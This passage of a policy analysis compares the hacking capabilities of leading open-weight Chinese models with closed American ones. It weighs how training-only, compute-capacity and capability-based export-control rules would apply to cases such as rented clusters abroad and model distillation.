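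The gap in hacking skills between open and closed models has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar hacking skills. In 2025, the open models it tested were 6 to 10 months behind. In mid-2026, the leading open models, which were the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind.

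AISI's comparison covers only hacking and doesn't include closed Chinese models. The gap also depended on the task. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a longer attack, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older model that had not been among the best. The comparison also doesn't show whether open models could match the large improvements that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models.

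A developer only a few months behind the leaders can have much less computing power. According to Ord, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to pre-train leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. If better methods also made each unit of compute three times as effective every year, effective compute grew 15-fold a year. At that rate, a developer 4 to 7 months behind has between two fifths and a fifth of the leaders' effective compute. It could stay that close with a far smaller share of the leaders' chips by using newer methods or distilling stronger models.

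The shortage hasn't made the leading Chinese models expensive to use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Claude model. These prices may not reflect the companies' real costs.

Nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built without the controls, and the controls were incomplete, because companies could still buy chips just below the limits and rent better ones abroad. The gap might have closed completely without the controls, so its narrowing doesn't show that they failed. They have probably delayed Chinese developers by months, and by longer for work that needs many chips at once. It is too early to measure the effect of the remote access rule.

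According to AISI, a delay of a few months gives defenders a chance to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities. How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders act, and many organizations take longer than four months to replace old software.

### Three kinds of rule compared

The following table applies three possible rules to the same cases. The training-only rule has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the capacity rule works like § 744.24. The capability-based rule requires a license to train, release or provide access to a model that passes a test of dangerous skills.

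| Case | Training-only rule | Capacity rule | Capability-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company trains a model with 10²⁷ operations on chips rented in Malaysia | Covered | Covered | Covered once someone tests the model |
| A Chinese company trains a model like R1 on 757 H100s abroad | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the model passes the test |
| A Chinese company runs a downloaded model on 36,000 B200s abroad | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, because the model is already public |
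| A hacking group runs a downloaded model on a few dozen H100s | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, for the same reason |
| A Chinese company buys answers from a dangerous American model | Not covered | Not clearly covered | Covered |
| A Chinese company trains a harmless weather model with 10²⁶ operations abroad | Covered | Covered if the cluster is above the limit | Not covered |

A training-only rule is the weakest of the three against a company that is catching up. If training efficiency improves even threefold a year, reaching the same capability takes a tenth of the operations after about two years. A government would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more ordinary research. The rule would also not restrict how the model is used after training.

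A capacity rule works better as an export control because it slows frontier training and restricts large-scale inference. However, it misses small, skilled efforts, and it restricts large harmless projects unless BIS licenses or exempts them.

Capability is the closest of the three measures to the danger itself. OpenAI's safety framework uses a capability test. A model reaches its "Critical" cybersecurity level if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

 

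The result of such a test depends on its conditions. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, an increase that could be enough to cross a danger threshold. A capability-based rule would therefore have to specify the inference budget, the tools and whether the safeguards are on. It would also need regular updates, because an inference budget that is too expensive for most attackers this year may be affordable next year.

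Timing is a bigger problem for export controls. A supplier has to decide whether to ship chips before anyone has trained a model on them, so there is nothing to test. Developers can sometimes get an early warning. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level, and it strengthened its security in response. BIS has no similar access to a model that a Chinese company trains privately.

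BIS could combine the two approaches in its licenses. It could let a Chinese company rent a large cluster on condition that an independent laboratory tests any model trained there, using a stated inference budget, before the weights leave the data center. A company with a harmless model could then get the computing power it needs, and BIS would learn something about the models that are not harmless. The condition would not cover models trained in China or on clusters below the limit, so a company planning a dangerous model would have good reason to train it in one of those ways.
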